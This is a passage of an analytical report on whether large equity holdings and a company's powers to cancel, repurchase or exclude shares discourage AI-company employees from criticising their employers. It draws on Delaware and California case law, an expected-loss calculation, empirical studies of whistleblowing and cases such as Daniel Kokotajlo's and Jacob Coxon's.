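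OpenAI's old terms were also weaker because staff first saw the promise of lifelong silence when they left. Rutledge and the former partners in *Cantor Fitzgerald* had accepted the competition terms in advance, but OpenAI's employees can hardly have chosen to trade their equity for silence if nobody had told them about the trade.

A Delaware court would probably enforce a clear speech condition that lasted a year or two, if a well-paid employee had accepted it with her original grant. A lifelong ban that first appears in the exit papers would be much easier to challenge. Whistleblower laws could still limit either one.

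### Good faith and the timing of a repurchase

A company that follows a contract's wording can still lose in court if it acts in bad faith, because courts read into most contracts a duty not to cheat the other side of the benefit of the deal. Two American judges famously disagreed about how far that duty protects an employee whose company buys back her shares.

James Jordan worked for Duff & Phelps, a Chicago financial research firm, and owned 188 of its shares. He had agreed to sell them back at book value, an accounting measure of the firm's worth, when he left, whatever the reason. In November 1983, he resigned to take a job in Houston. The firm had been exploring a sale but hadn't told him. At the end of the year, it sent him a cheque for $23,225 for his shares. Days later, the firm announced a merger that valued it at $50 million. If Jordan had stayed and finished paying for another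 62 shares, he could have received $452,000 in cash and up to $194,000 later.

Easterbrook's (1987) majority opinion in *Jordan v. Duff and Phelps, Inc* held that a closely held company, one with few shareholders, must tell shareholders important facts before it buys their stock. The court rejected the firm's argument that it owed Jordan no such information and sent the case back for a trial. Easterbrook also thought that if Jordan had not resigned and the firm had dismissed him the day before the merger, openly to keep his share of the money, it would have broken an implied promise, even though it could normally dismiss him whenever it liked.

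Richard Posner dissented. He thought the written agreement settled the matter because it tied Jordan's shares to his job and gave him no right to keep that job. If the firm could have told him about the merger and then dismissed him, the disclosure would not have helped him. Posner thought a firm's need for a good reputation protected employees better, and that they accepted some risk for a chance at large gains. Henderson, in *Deconstructing Duff and Phelps*, calls the dissent Posner's "only canonical opinion" in corporate law.

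The majority opinion offers a critic only limited help. Jordan had chosen when to leave, so news of a merger could have changed his mind. If a company can buy the engineer's shares whenever it wants, she has no decision to make, and knowing about a coming funding round wouldn't let her keep them. The passage about dismissal was also hypothetical, since Jordan had resigned, and it concerned an employer that admitted its motive. A company that takes the engineer's shares because of her article is unlikely to admit that in writing.

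The motive also differs, since Easterbrook was worried about a firm that takes an employee's gains for itself. A company that buys back a critic's shares at their full market price may be punishing her, but it isn't keeping money she earned. The good-faith argument is strongest when the company chooses both the timing of the buyback and a low price.

Delaware law is closer to Posner's view. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), retired officers of the consulting firm Booz Allen sued because the firm had bought back their shares at book value shortly before selling part of its business for $2.54 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two that there was no breach of good faith, because the contract expressly allowed the repurchase. In *Cantor Fitzgerald*, the court quoted *Nemec*'s statement that people may make "good and bad contracts" and that "the law enforces both".

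In Delaware, good faith can still matter where a contract leaves a gap. The published pages of OpenAI's Aestas agreement let the company pay "Fair Market Value" but don't define the term. If OpenAI had paid a critic $120 a unit while investors were paying $200, she could have argued that it had not set the price honestly. If the contract had fixed the price at book value, that argument would probably have failed.

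### Vested equity as wages in California

California law is more favourable to employees, and many AI staff live there. Employers must promptly pay departing staff all earned wages, cannot take back wages already paid and cannot use a contract to avoid these duties. If vested equity counts as wages, a company that cancels it may be breaking the law even if the employee signed an agreement allowing it.

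The California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009) supports the first half of that argument. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay as company stock at a 25% discount. He would lose the stock if he resigned within two years of receiving it. He resigned in March 1996, before any of it had vested, and lost 82 shares and the pay he had used to buy them.

The court held that the restricted stock was a form of wages but that Schachter had no right to it, because he left before completing the two years he had agreed to work for full ownership. The case confirms that employers can take back unvested equity from people who resign. It also suggests that an employer cannot take back stock once an employee has met all the conditions for earning it, though the court did not have to decide that point.

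A company could try to get around this with a grant agreement under which an employee fully earns her shares only if she doesn't criticise the company for two years after leaving. Schachter's case might support such a condition, because it let the plan's terms largely determine when an employee has earned incentive pay. A court might accept the condition, or it might see it as an attempt to take back pay for work she had finished. The company would have a harder time defending it if it had already told her the shares were vested and reported them as income to the tax authorities.

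The kind of equity also matters. In 1999, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in *IBM v. Bajorek* that stock options were not wages under the law against taking back wages. Shares an employee already owns fit *Schachter* better, while undelivered RSUs and OpenAI's old PPUs fall in between.

*Schachter* also gives some support to employees dismissed before their stock vests. Citigroup's plan refunded the pay of anyone it dismissed without cause. The court noted that this was consistent with the general principle that one party to a contract may not prevent the other from completing it. It cited state guidance that an employee dismissed without good cause may be entitled to part of a promised bonus. The engineer could use this reasoning to claim some of her unvested units, but she would have to overcome a grant agreement that makes them lapse on any dismissal.

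California's Labor Code also limits exit agreements. Under section 206.5, an employer can't require a worker to waive a wage claim in order to be paid wages already owed. If vested units are wages, OpenAI's old demand that departing staff sign a release or lose their vested units would have been legally vulnerable on that ground alone.

An employer may reply that the contract chose Delaware law. Section 925 of the Labor Code often lets employees who mainly live and work in California reject such a term if the employer made it a condition of employment and they didn't have their own lawyer in negotiating it. The two sides could still dispute whether accepting an equity grant was a condition of the job. If an employee forfeits equity for competing with the employer, the choice of law could decide the case. California generally bans non-compete agreements, and in 1965 its Supreme Court struck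 down a term that ended a retired employee's pension if he joined a competitor.

California's securities regulations also once restricted repurchase prices. Under a common exemption for staff share plans, a company generally had to pay at least fair market value for a departing employee's shares. It could instead pay the price the employee originally paid, provided its right to do so lapsed at a rate of at least 20% a year over five years. California relaxed these rules in 2007 and appears to have dropped the price limits, so an employee with a recent grant probably can't rely on them. She could still argue that a company takes back wages when it buys her vested shares for far less than they are worth, but the court in *Schachter* did not address that argument.

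### How strong each challenge would be

The table assumes that the critic can prove she was targeted for what she said and that no whistleblower law applies.

| What the company does | Main rule | Strength of a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses her before equity vests | She has not yet earned the equity, but courts may object to a dismissal made to stop her earning it | Usually weak |
| Cancels vested equity without a contract term that allows it | Breach of contract | Strong |
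| Cancels vested equity under a clear speech condition in the original grant | Delaware favours contracts as written; California protects earned wages | Fairly weak in Delaware; stronger in California, especially for shares |
| Cancels vested equity because she refused a new promise of silence | The company can demand only what the contract allows; California restricts waivers of wage claims | Fairly strong |
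| Buys back vested equity at market price | The contract's repurchase term | Weak |
| Buys back vested equity below market price | The contract's price term, with good faith filling any gaps | Weak if the contract fixes the price; moderate if the company sets it |
| Leaves her out of a private company's tender offer | Regulation 14E, which gives no right to an invitation | Weak |
| Leaves her out of a tender offer for registered shares | The all-holders rule | Strong |

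## How much a critic stands to lose: a worked calculation

An employee has to decide whether to criticise her company before she knows how it will respond. She can estimate her expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The inputs below are illustrative and are not estimates of how any real company would behave.

### The formula and an example

Suppose a senior researcher at an unlisted AI developer is thinking of publishing an article about weak safety testing. Her expected loss is:

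Expected loss = qU + pV(1 − e^(−rT)) + sV

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of her vested equity | $10 million |
| U | Value of her unvested equity | $6 million |
| q | Added chance of dismissal if she speaks | 0.5 |
| p | Chance that the company excludes her from share sales until it lists | 0.3 |
| T | Years until the listing | 3 |
| r | Yearly discount for delay and risk | 0.25 |
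| s | Fall in share value caused by her article | 0.01 |

The term qU covers dismissal. A 50% chance of losing $6 million is an expected loss of $3.0 million.

The middle term covers exclusion from share sales. The factor e^(−rT) is what a dollar received after T years is worth to her today. With r at 0.25, a dollar is worth 78 cents if she waits one year and 47 cents if she waits three. Exclusion for three years therefore costs her 53% of the value of her vested equity, or about $5.3 million. A 30% chance of that is an expected loss of about $1.58 million.

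The term sV is the fall in the value of her own shares, which is $100,000. The total is about $4.7 million.

Holdings of this size are common at the leading companies. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million each when the company listed, and that 600 held more than $100 million. At OpenAI, the 600 or so people who sold shares in October 2025 received an average of about $11 million, based on The Decoder's totals. Excluding the 75 or so who sold the maximum, the average was about $8 million.

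### How uncertain the inputs are

The chance of dismissal is hard to estimate. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, studied people who sued under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. Employees reported being fired in more than a third of cases and facing no retaliation in 21%. If q is one third, the researcher's total falls to $3.7 million. But people who end up in court may have been treated worse than most, and someone who publicly criticises safety testing may have less legal protection than someone who reports fraud.

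The formula also leaves out the equity she could earn elsewhere. If a new employer gives her $3 million of equity for the same years of work, the dismissal term halves to $1.5 million.

There is no documented case of an AI company barring a critic from a sale, so the public record doesn't support 30% as a real rate of exclusion. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss from exclusion is only $53,000. But her decision depends on what she believes the chance is, and a threat in her exit papers could lead her to believe it is 30%.

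The cost of exclusion depends heavily on how soon the company lists. OpenAI had confidentially filed draft listing papers by June 2026 but had not set a date, according to *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese news report by 李佳. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027. If the researcher worked at OpenAI, the exclusion term would be about $350,000 if the listing were six months away, and about $940,000 if it slipped by another year.

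A 53% discount for a three-year wait is high. *Valuing Thinly-Traded Assets* (Longstaff, 2014) calculated that discounts for illiquidity can approach 30% to 50%. At 30%, the exclusion term would be $900,000. The discount also depends on how fast she expects the shares to grow. If she expects 15% a year, the net discount is 10% a year and the term falls to about $780,000. If she expects 25%, waiting costs her nothing. Some Anthropic employees may have reasoned this way when they held on to their shares in early 2026, as 金融界 suggested.

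The formula also assumes that a colleague who isn't excluded can sell everything at once. In Anthropic's 2025 sale, each person could sell only 20% of their shares. Suppose the researcher's company holds three sales a year apart, starting now, and lets people sell 20% of their original holding in each. Missing all three would cost her about $1.9 million, so a 30% chance of exclusion would have an expected cost of about $580,000.

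With a one-third chance of dismissal, $3 million of equity from a new employer and capped yearly sales, her total is about $1.7 million. The $4.7 million figure is therefore probably high for someone with her holdings and good job prospects.

### Cancellation, a listing and earlier sales

The table changes one part of the original example at a time. The last column shows which input reduces the total most when halved. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

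| Case | Dismissal | Exclusion or cancellation | Fall in share value | Total | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.00 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 4.68 | q or U |
| 30% chance of cancellation instead of exclusion | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 6.07 | V, narrowly ahead of q and U |
| Certain cancellation | 3.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 13.00 | V |
| Listed company (p = 0) | 3.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 3.10 | q or U |
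| She has already sold 80% of her vested equity | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 3.34 | q or U |
| She has already left the company | 0 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 1.68 | V, narrowly ahead of p |

At the same probability, cancellation costs a holder about twice as much as exclusion, because an excluded holder can still sell her shares after the listing. If the company cancels all her vested equity, she loses nothing more when the share price later falls, so the last term is zero. Under OpenAI's old contract, the probability of cancellation was, on paper, 100% for anyone who refused to sign a release, though the company says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

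A listing reduces the researcher's expected loss by only about a third. She can sell her vested shares on the exchange after any lock-up, a period following the listing in which existing holders have agreed not to sell. But the company can still dismiss her, and she would then lose her unvested equity. For someone who has already left, a listing removes almost all of the risk.

Selling 80% of her vested equity in an earlier tender offer reduces her expected loss by only 29% if she still works at the company. If she then leaves for another job before publishing her article, her expected loss falls to about $340,000.

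### Fear, ownership and independence

A large holding can affect what an employee says in at least three ways, and they don't all favour silence.

Fear of a penalty accounts for almost all of the $4.7 million. That fear depends on whether she thinks the company can hurt her financially and might do so. The company could reduce it by giving up the power to cancel her equity, or by promising in a contract to let her take part in every share sale.

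Even if nobody at the company would ever punish her, she has a reason as a shareholder to protect its reputation, because she loses money if it does badly. For most employees, this reason is weak in dollar terms. But each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had more than $20 billion at the listing, according to Cameron, so a 1% fall would cost each of them more than $200 million.

An ordinary employee would struggle to notice a 1% fall in the share price. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on November 19, 2026, and closed at $81.91 five days later, a drop of 27%, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A holding worth $10 million at the first trade would have lost about $2.7 million. In a study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, companies' share prices generally stayed weak for a couple of years after whistleblowers alleged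 financial wrongdoing, according to the University of Georgia. Some of that weakness probably came from the underlying problems, which would have hurt shareholders eventually even if nobody had spoken.

Owning shares can also give the researcher a reason to speak. If she thinks a hidden flaw could cause a disaster that destroys the company, getting it fixed early protects her shares. She would probably raise it privately first, since a public article might lower the share price before the company fixed anything.

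Cash she has already received makes her more independent, and so more likely to speak. Suppose she has sold $8 million of shares and kept $5 million after tax. If her household spends $200,000 a year, that would cover 25 years without a salary. She could pay a lawyer, turn down a settlement that required silence, and wait for the listing if the company excluded her from share sales. The company usually can't take the money back, although some contracts, like the one in the *LKQ* case, let an employer reclaim the proceeds of shares already sold.

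This may apply to many AI staff. According to Wilson, early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold an estimated $14 billion of shares by June 2026. OpenAI's $7 billion sale came two months later.

Research on unemployment benefits supports the idea that people speak more freely when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose, especially at firms where retaliation was more likely. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) found that sexual harassment charges became more than 30% more selective after North Carolina cut benefits by 50%, which suggests that more victims with weaker cases kept quiet. Neither study focuses on millionaires, and an AI researcher who could easily find another job may not need the extra security.

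Financial independence also makes it easier to leave without saying anything. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo’s *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly wealthy staff would quit. A researcher unhappy with the company's safety testing might retire instead of speaking out.

### Why the same loss hurts some people more

A $10 million loss is much worse for someone who has little else. Suppose two former employees each have $10 million of vested equity. One also has $500,000 in savings, and the other has $30 million in cash and other investments. If the company cancels their equity, the first loses 95% of her wealth and the second loses 25%.

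Economists often model this difference by assuming that losing a given percentage of wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, and treating the equity as cash, the person with $500,000 of savings would give up to $6.3 million to avoid a 30% chance of cancellation, while the person with $30 million elsewhere would give up to about $3.3 million. The expected loss is $3 million for both, so the formula is a reasonable guide for the wealthier person but badly understates how much the risk matters to the other.

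Concentrated wealth also makes exclusion from a sale more harmful, because the holder can't move her money into safer investments. Hall and Murphy, in *The Trouble with Stock Options*, argue that employees who dislike risk and have much of their wealth tied to one company value stock options at significantly less than they cost the company to grant. Such an employee might accept $7 million in cash for shares worth $10 million on paper. If her shares were cancelled, she would lose somewhat less than their paper value suggests, but missing a chance to sell at the full price would hurt her more than it would hurt a colleague with diversified savings.

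The harm to a critic depends on how much money she would have left, as well as the percentage of her wealth she would lose. Someone with $100 million in company shares and $5 million in the bank has 95% of her wealth in one company, but she could live comfortably if she lost all the shares. Someone with $1 million in shares and $50,000 in the bank has the same percentage in the company, but she might lose her house if she lost the shares.

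### Costs and motives outside the formula

The formula leaves out legal costs, which can matter even when they are small compared with the equity at stake. Sussek, in a University of Chicago dissertation, notes that employees may stay silent when the expected cost is more than they are willing or able to bear. A researcher with $16 million on paper might be willing to pay a lawyer $300,000 but not have the cash, particularly if she has just lost her salary and can't sell or borrow against her shares.

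The calculation also leaves out damage to her reputation and career. Dey and colleagues estimated, based on the neighbourhoods whistleblowers lived in, that their annual incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 lower than those of similar co-workers. Over ten years, that is at most about $65,000, or about 1% of the $6 million of unvested equity in the example. But an AI researcher whom the few leading companies refuse to hire could lose far more. Some losses are not financial. Sussek mentions shunning and verbal abuse, and *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a report on whistleblowers' experiences, includes time and intangible losses.

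Speaking out can also bring rewards. Dey and colleagues estimate the expected payment to a False Claims Act whistleblower at about $140,000, but a researcher who publishes an article about weak safety testing would usually get nothing.

Conscience can matter more to an employee than any of these sums. If the researcher believes an unsafe system could kill people, she may find silence harder to live with than the loss of $4.7 million. Another employee might feel bound by a promise of confidentiality and keep quiet even if she had no equity.

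Many employees also sincerely agree with their employer. Someone who thinks her company handles safety well has no criticism to publish. The formula calculates what anyone with her holdings could lose by criticizing the company, so a large figure doesn't show that the money keeps her quiet.

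## Studies of employee shareholding and whistleblowing

We need evidence about behaviour, not just estimates of how much a critic might lose, to know whether the possible loss keeps people quiet. Researchers have looked for that evidence mainly at ordinary companies. Some compared firms that gave staff different amounts of stock, some ran experiments, and others tracked what workers reported after a legal change made reporting safer.

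### Stock options at companies accused of misreporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 784 lawsuits between 1996 and 2011 in which shareholders accused 663 companies of misstating their accounts. They asked whether these companies gave more stock options to employees other than top executives, and whether whistleblowing was less likely at companies that gave more. The control group was every other company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

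The table shows average option grants to ordinary staff as a percentage of the company's shares, using figures from a summary by the legal writer Cydney Posner (2016).

| Companies | Period | Options granted |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | Before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused | During it | 2.49% |
| Accused | After it came to light | 1.67% |
| Control group | Comparison period | 1.62% |
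| Accused, with a whistleblower | During the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused, without a whistleblower | During the misreporting | 2.44% |

During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted 54% more options than the control group. Accused companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more than those with one. Their employees also held more options, covering 6.14% of the company's shares against 3.47%. (The last two rows of the table are both below 2.49%, so they must come from a slightly different set of companies.) Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing. Exposing a fraud usually lowers the share price, so employees with options lose money.

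The options may not have caused the silence, however. Companies that always pay heavily in options might also be more tempted to inflate their share price. The study therefore compares each accused company with itself over time as well as with the control group. Grants rose by about 15% when the alleged misreporting began and fell by a third after it came to light, which a permanent difference between companies can't explain. The study also counts options granted before the misreporting became public, so a whistleblower's disclosure can't have caused those grants to be smaller.

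The results of these comparisons could still have other explanations. An inflated share price makes options an attractive way to pay people, so grants could rise during a fraud even if no manager is thinking about whistleblowers. A company that treats its staff badly may also grant them few options and be more likely to provoke someone into reporting it.

The sums also look small for a bribe to help hide a fraud. In a hypothetical company with 100 million shares and 5,000 ordinary employees, the gap between 6.14% and 3.47% comes to 534 extra options each, worth about $5,300 if each option stands to gain $10. Managers could have steered larger grants to the few people who knew about the fraud, but company-wide totals don't show who received them.

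Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Call and colleagues also used the word "circumstantial" and acknowledged that they couldn't observe anyone's motives. In publicity for the study, however, Rajgopal said that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing, which the study doesn't establish.

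The sample also leaves out any company that hid its misreporting completely, so the study may miss the cases where options were most effective at keeping people quiet. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, reports that only about 10% of the accused companies had a whistleblower, so the comparison that matters most for speech depends on a small group.

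A related study makes it more plausible that options change how ordinary staff behave. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when companies gave staff more options, they also managed their reported profits more, mainly through real business decisions, such as delaying spending, rather than accounting choices. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the pattern. But the study measured what companies did to their profits, and an employee can help her company hit a profit target without keeping quiet about anything illegal.

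### Experiments with options and restricted stock

An experiment can change a person's equity while keeping everything else the same. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft marked as under substantial revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 people who had received options a story about a manager who discovers accounting fraud. Options made up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. Depending on the version of the story, the first 25% of the options vested the next day or in four years. The share price was $30, and the options let the manager buy at either $20, for a profit, or $40, for a loss. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

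Participants were most willing to report the fraud, at 6.04, when profitable options were about to vest. This is surprising because they had the most to lose then. The paper suggests that people with something at stake want to stop a fraud before it does more damage to the company. Among those whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and most participants knew that this would be insider trading. Employees of an unlisted company usually can't sell their stock before speaking out, whether legally or illegally.

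The option holders' average score was 5.69, against 5.85 for a comparison group of 216 employees, a difference small enough to be chance. This is at most weak evidence that options alone don't keep people quiet, because 57% of the comparison group had held options at some time. People who score nearly 6 out of 7 when imagining an anonymous report may also be much less willing to report wrongdoing when their own job is at risk.

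Restricted stock, which the holder can't sell until certain conditions are met, is closer to what staff own at a private AI company. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment in which, when a large reward was available, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report wrongdoing than managers with unrestricted stock. Without a large reward, restricted stock could discourage reporting. An AI employee who publicly criticises lawful but risky conduct will rarely earn a reward, so the second result is more relevant.

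### What rewards do to the decision

Evidence from real frauds also suggests that money affects who comes forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined who exposed 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. People were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or a monetary reward. The hope of a better reputation generally had little effect, except on journalists covering large cases.

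Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries. The government pays for much of health care, so employees who discover fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, but *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made people more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives.

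If a reward can persuade people to speak, the prospect of losing money can probably persuade some of them not to, and a reward may not offset that threat. In *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, an experiment with adults, offering money increased trust in the organisation, and with it the willingness to report, when the threat of retaliation was low, but made no significant difference to trust when the threat was high. A company that wants staff to report problems may therefore get more reports by removing a threat than by adding a bonus.

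### When retaliation costs less

The increases in unemployment benefits that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied are a good test of whether fear of dismissal deters workers from reporting problems, because they reduced the financial loss from being fired but did not change what workers knew or owned. Safety complaints rose, and so did violations and penalties. Penalties would probably not have risen if the extra complaints had been frivolous. Some workers had apparently been keeping quiet about real problems, and a sum far smaller than a typical AI equity grant was enough to persuade them to complain.

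States may raise benefits when other things, such as the local economy, are also changing, but that would not easily explain why the effect was concentrated where retaliation was more likely.

Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes or unsure that a regulator will investigate. DeHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, report that the study found regulators' press releases significantly increased tips at similar workplaces. Press releases don't give employees more money or job security. An AI employee with a large holding may likewise keep quiet because she doesn't know whom to tell, and an observer could easily attribute her silence to the equity.

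### What workers disclose when confidentiality agreements are narrower

Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020 stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines the laws' effects using about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers.

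They first compared industries where these agreements are common with industries where they are rarer, before and after each law. Then they subtracted the same difference in states that hadn't passed such a law. This removes the effect of anything that changed across a whole state, such as new harassment training, or across an industry nationwide.

Workers became more critical of their employers. In the version published in 2026, the average rating fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more about their employer's faults but no more about its strengths, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). In the 2022 draft, people who left poor ratings also became about a fifth less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they feared retaliation less.

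Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, and most of the more than 100 lawsuits employers brought to identify reviewers failed. The agreements still seem to have deterred people. This is the best evidence that a contract can keep workers quiet even when the employer has little chance of enforcing it, as may have happened with OpenAI's old exit terms.

One weakness of the study is that it estimates who had signed an agreement from averages for 15 broad industries, not from individual contracts. Its evidence is also less certain for formal complaints than for reviews. Sexual harassment complaints to the federal government rose by 26%, but the increase among women was not statistically significant. Safety inspections prompted by complaints rose by an estimated 43%. That increase could also have been due to chance, and workers had new reasons to complain during the pandemic.

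Later work supports the finding on safety. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, found a significant increase in whistleblower-initiated inspections in states that restricted the agreements. deHaan and colleagues used laws passed by 13 states to compare workplaces of the same company in different states, and found that safety and other working conditions improved. Worse conditions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the increase in complaints.

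deHaan and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which employees gave their reasons for obeying broad confidentiality agreements. They feared lawsuits, damage to their reputation, trouble finding another job and the loss of severance pay. The last of these is closest to the loss of equity, because in both cases the company withholds money from someone who breaks a promise to keep quiet.

Making it easier for employees to speak can affect whom startups hire. Chen, Ma and Zhang studied more than 50,000 venture-funded startups in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* and found that laws weakening confidentiality agreements in harassment cases reduced the hiring of women by about 8%. The drop was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated startups. Some founders may have avoided hiring people they thought likely to bring a complaint. An AI company that lost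 its leverage over staff might similarly become warier of applicants who seem likely to criticise it.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

None of these studies measures the effect of an employer's power to cancel vested equity or exclude someone from a share sale. Call and colleagues address equity most directly, but the mechanism they propose is an owner's interest in a high share price, which would operate even if the employer had no power over the options. The research on unemployment benefits and confidentiality agreements deals with fear of the employer, which is closer to the problem at a private AI company, but most workers in those studies had no large holdings at stake.

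Employees who own shares probably have less reason to stay silent at an AI company than at a company committing fraud. When a company has inflated its profits, its share price depends partly on the lie, so a whistleblower who exposes it can wipe out much of her own gain. An article about weak safety testing may barely move the price. Employees who took part in a fraud also risk prosecution if they expose it, whereas an AI researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast has usually done nothing illegal.

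Employees probably fear their employer more at an unlisted company such as OpenAI, where they still need the company's cooperation to sell their shares. Anthropic and SpaceX now more closely resemble the listed companies in the research.

AI employees' holdings are also much larger. If a few thousand dollars of options did keep people quiet in the misreporting cases, millions should have a larger effect, though probably not a proportionally larger one. Cash from past share sales reduces the effect.

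Many concerns about AI involve lawful conduct, which makes employees more likely to stay silent. A researcher who believes that a lawful product launch is reckless lacks the protection and rewards that the law offers for reporting fraud, and there may be no regulator with the power to act on her warning.

Uncertainty about the risk could make an employee either less or more likely to speak out. An employee who discovers false accounts knows that something is wrong, while one who thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster can more easily persuade herself that her colleagues are right, stay quiet and keep her shares. On the other hand, she can give her opinion about the risk without revealing a secret document, and if she believes many lives are at stake, she has a stronger moral reason to speak than someone who has found a false invoice.

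These differences suggest that fear of retaliation matters at least as much at a private AI company as at the firms in these studies, and that the ordinary wish to protect a share price matters less. How much either matters is unknown. OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release most former employees from their promises not to criticise it could allow a more direct test. A researcher could count how often they criticised the company in public before and after the release, and compare the change with that among former staff of a company that hadn't changed its terms. But the scandal that led to the release also gave them more to criticise and led more reporters to contact them, either of which could explain an increase.

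## What AI employees with large holdings have done

Nobody has measured how equity affects what staff at private AI companies say. The most direct evidence comes from a few cases in which employees criticised their company or opposed its leaders. The table shows how much equity they held at the time and what they lost as a result.

| Who | Equity at the time | What they did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
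| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Vested OpenAI units, about 85% of his family's net worth | Refused OpenAI's exit terms | Apparently no equity in the end |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Unvested Anthropic equity; some OpenAI equity | Resigned and warned the public about AI | All his Anthropic equity |
| Three OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | Unreported | Published a letter after OpenAI dismissed them | Jobs already lost; effect on equity unreported |
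| About 700 OpenAI employees, 2023 | Individual holdings unreported; a share sale was pending | Threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman | No known cost |
| OpenAI employees, 2026 | Individual holdings unreported | Opposed their president's political donations | No reported penalty |

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He refused to sign the lifelong promise not to criticise the company, believing that he would lose his vested units as a result.

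If OpenAI's account is right, he kept his equity. But he made his decision before the company said so, when he stood to lose all of it under the contract.

Even a one-in-ten chance of cancellation meant an expected loss of 8.5% of his family's wealth. If equal percentage losses hurt equally, avoiding that risk was worth about 17% of the family's wealth. He could have avoided it for nothing by signing, but he didn't. The threat of a ruinous loss therefore doesn't silence everyone, although it may have silenced many others, since most departing employees signed.

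Kokotajlo kept criticising OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that in August he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith".

Other former employees opposed OpenAI when doing so may have been against their financial interest. In 2025, twelve asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and several, including Kokotajlo, then signed an open letter against its planned restructuring, according to Fortune. The amount of equity the signatories still held has not been reported. Any who still had profit participation units were opposing a change that would likely raise the units' value by removing the cap on profits. But OpenAI had already withdrawn its old exit terms, so they had much less to fear than Kokotajlo did in April 2024.

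### Jacob Coxon's resignation before vesting

Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. In his post announcing the resignation, he warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The size of his grant is not public. If it vested evenly over four years, he would have earned an eighth of it after six months, or $1.25 million of a $10 million grant, for example. His first vesting date would have been in about early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. He may not have known the listing date when he resigned, but he gave up stock that he could probably have sold on an exchange within a year or so.

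Coxon lost this equity because he resigned, and he would have lost the same amount if he had said nothing. His case is therefore weak evidence about how much money employees lose by criticizing their company. It is better evidence that an approaching vesting date doesn't always keep a worried employee from leaving, though an employee of four months usually has less to lose than someone with several years of grants.

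Giving up the stock also made him easier to believe. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. A sceptic can dismiss a shareholder's alarming statement as advertising for a powerful product, but that is harder when the speaker has just given up his shares. The sacrifice doesn't explain the size of his audience, because his post had already drawn more than 115 million views when Mills reported that he had given up the stock.

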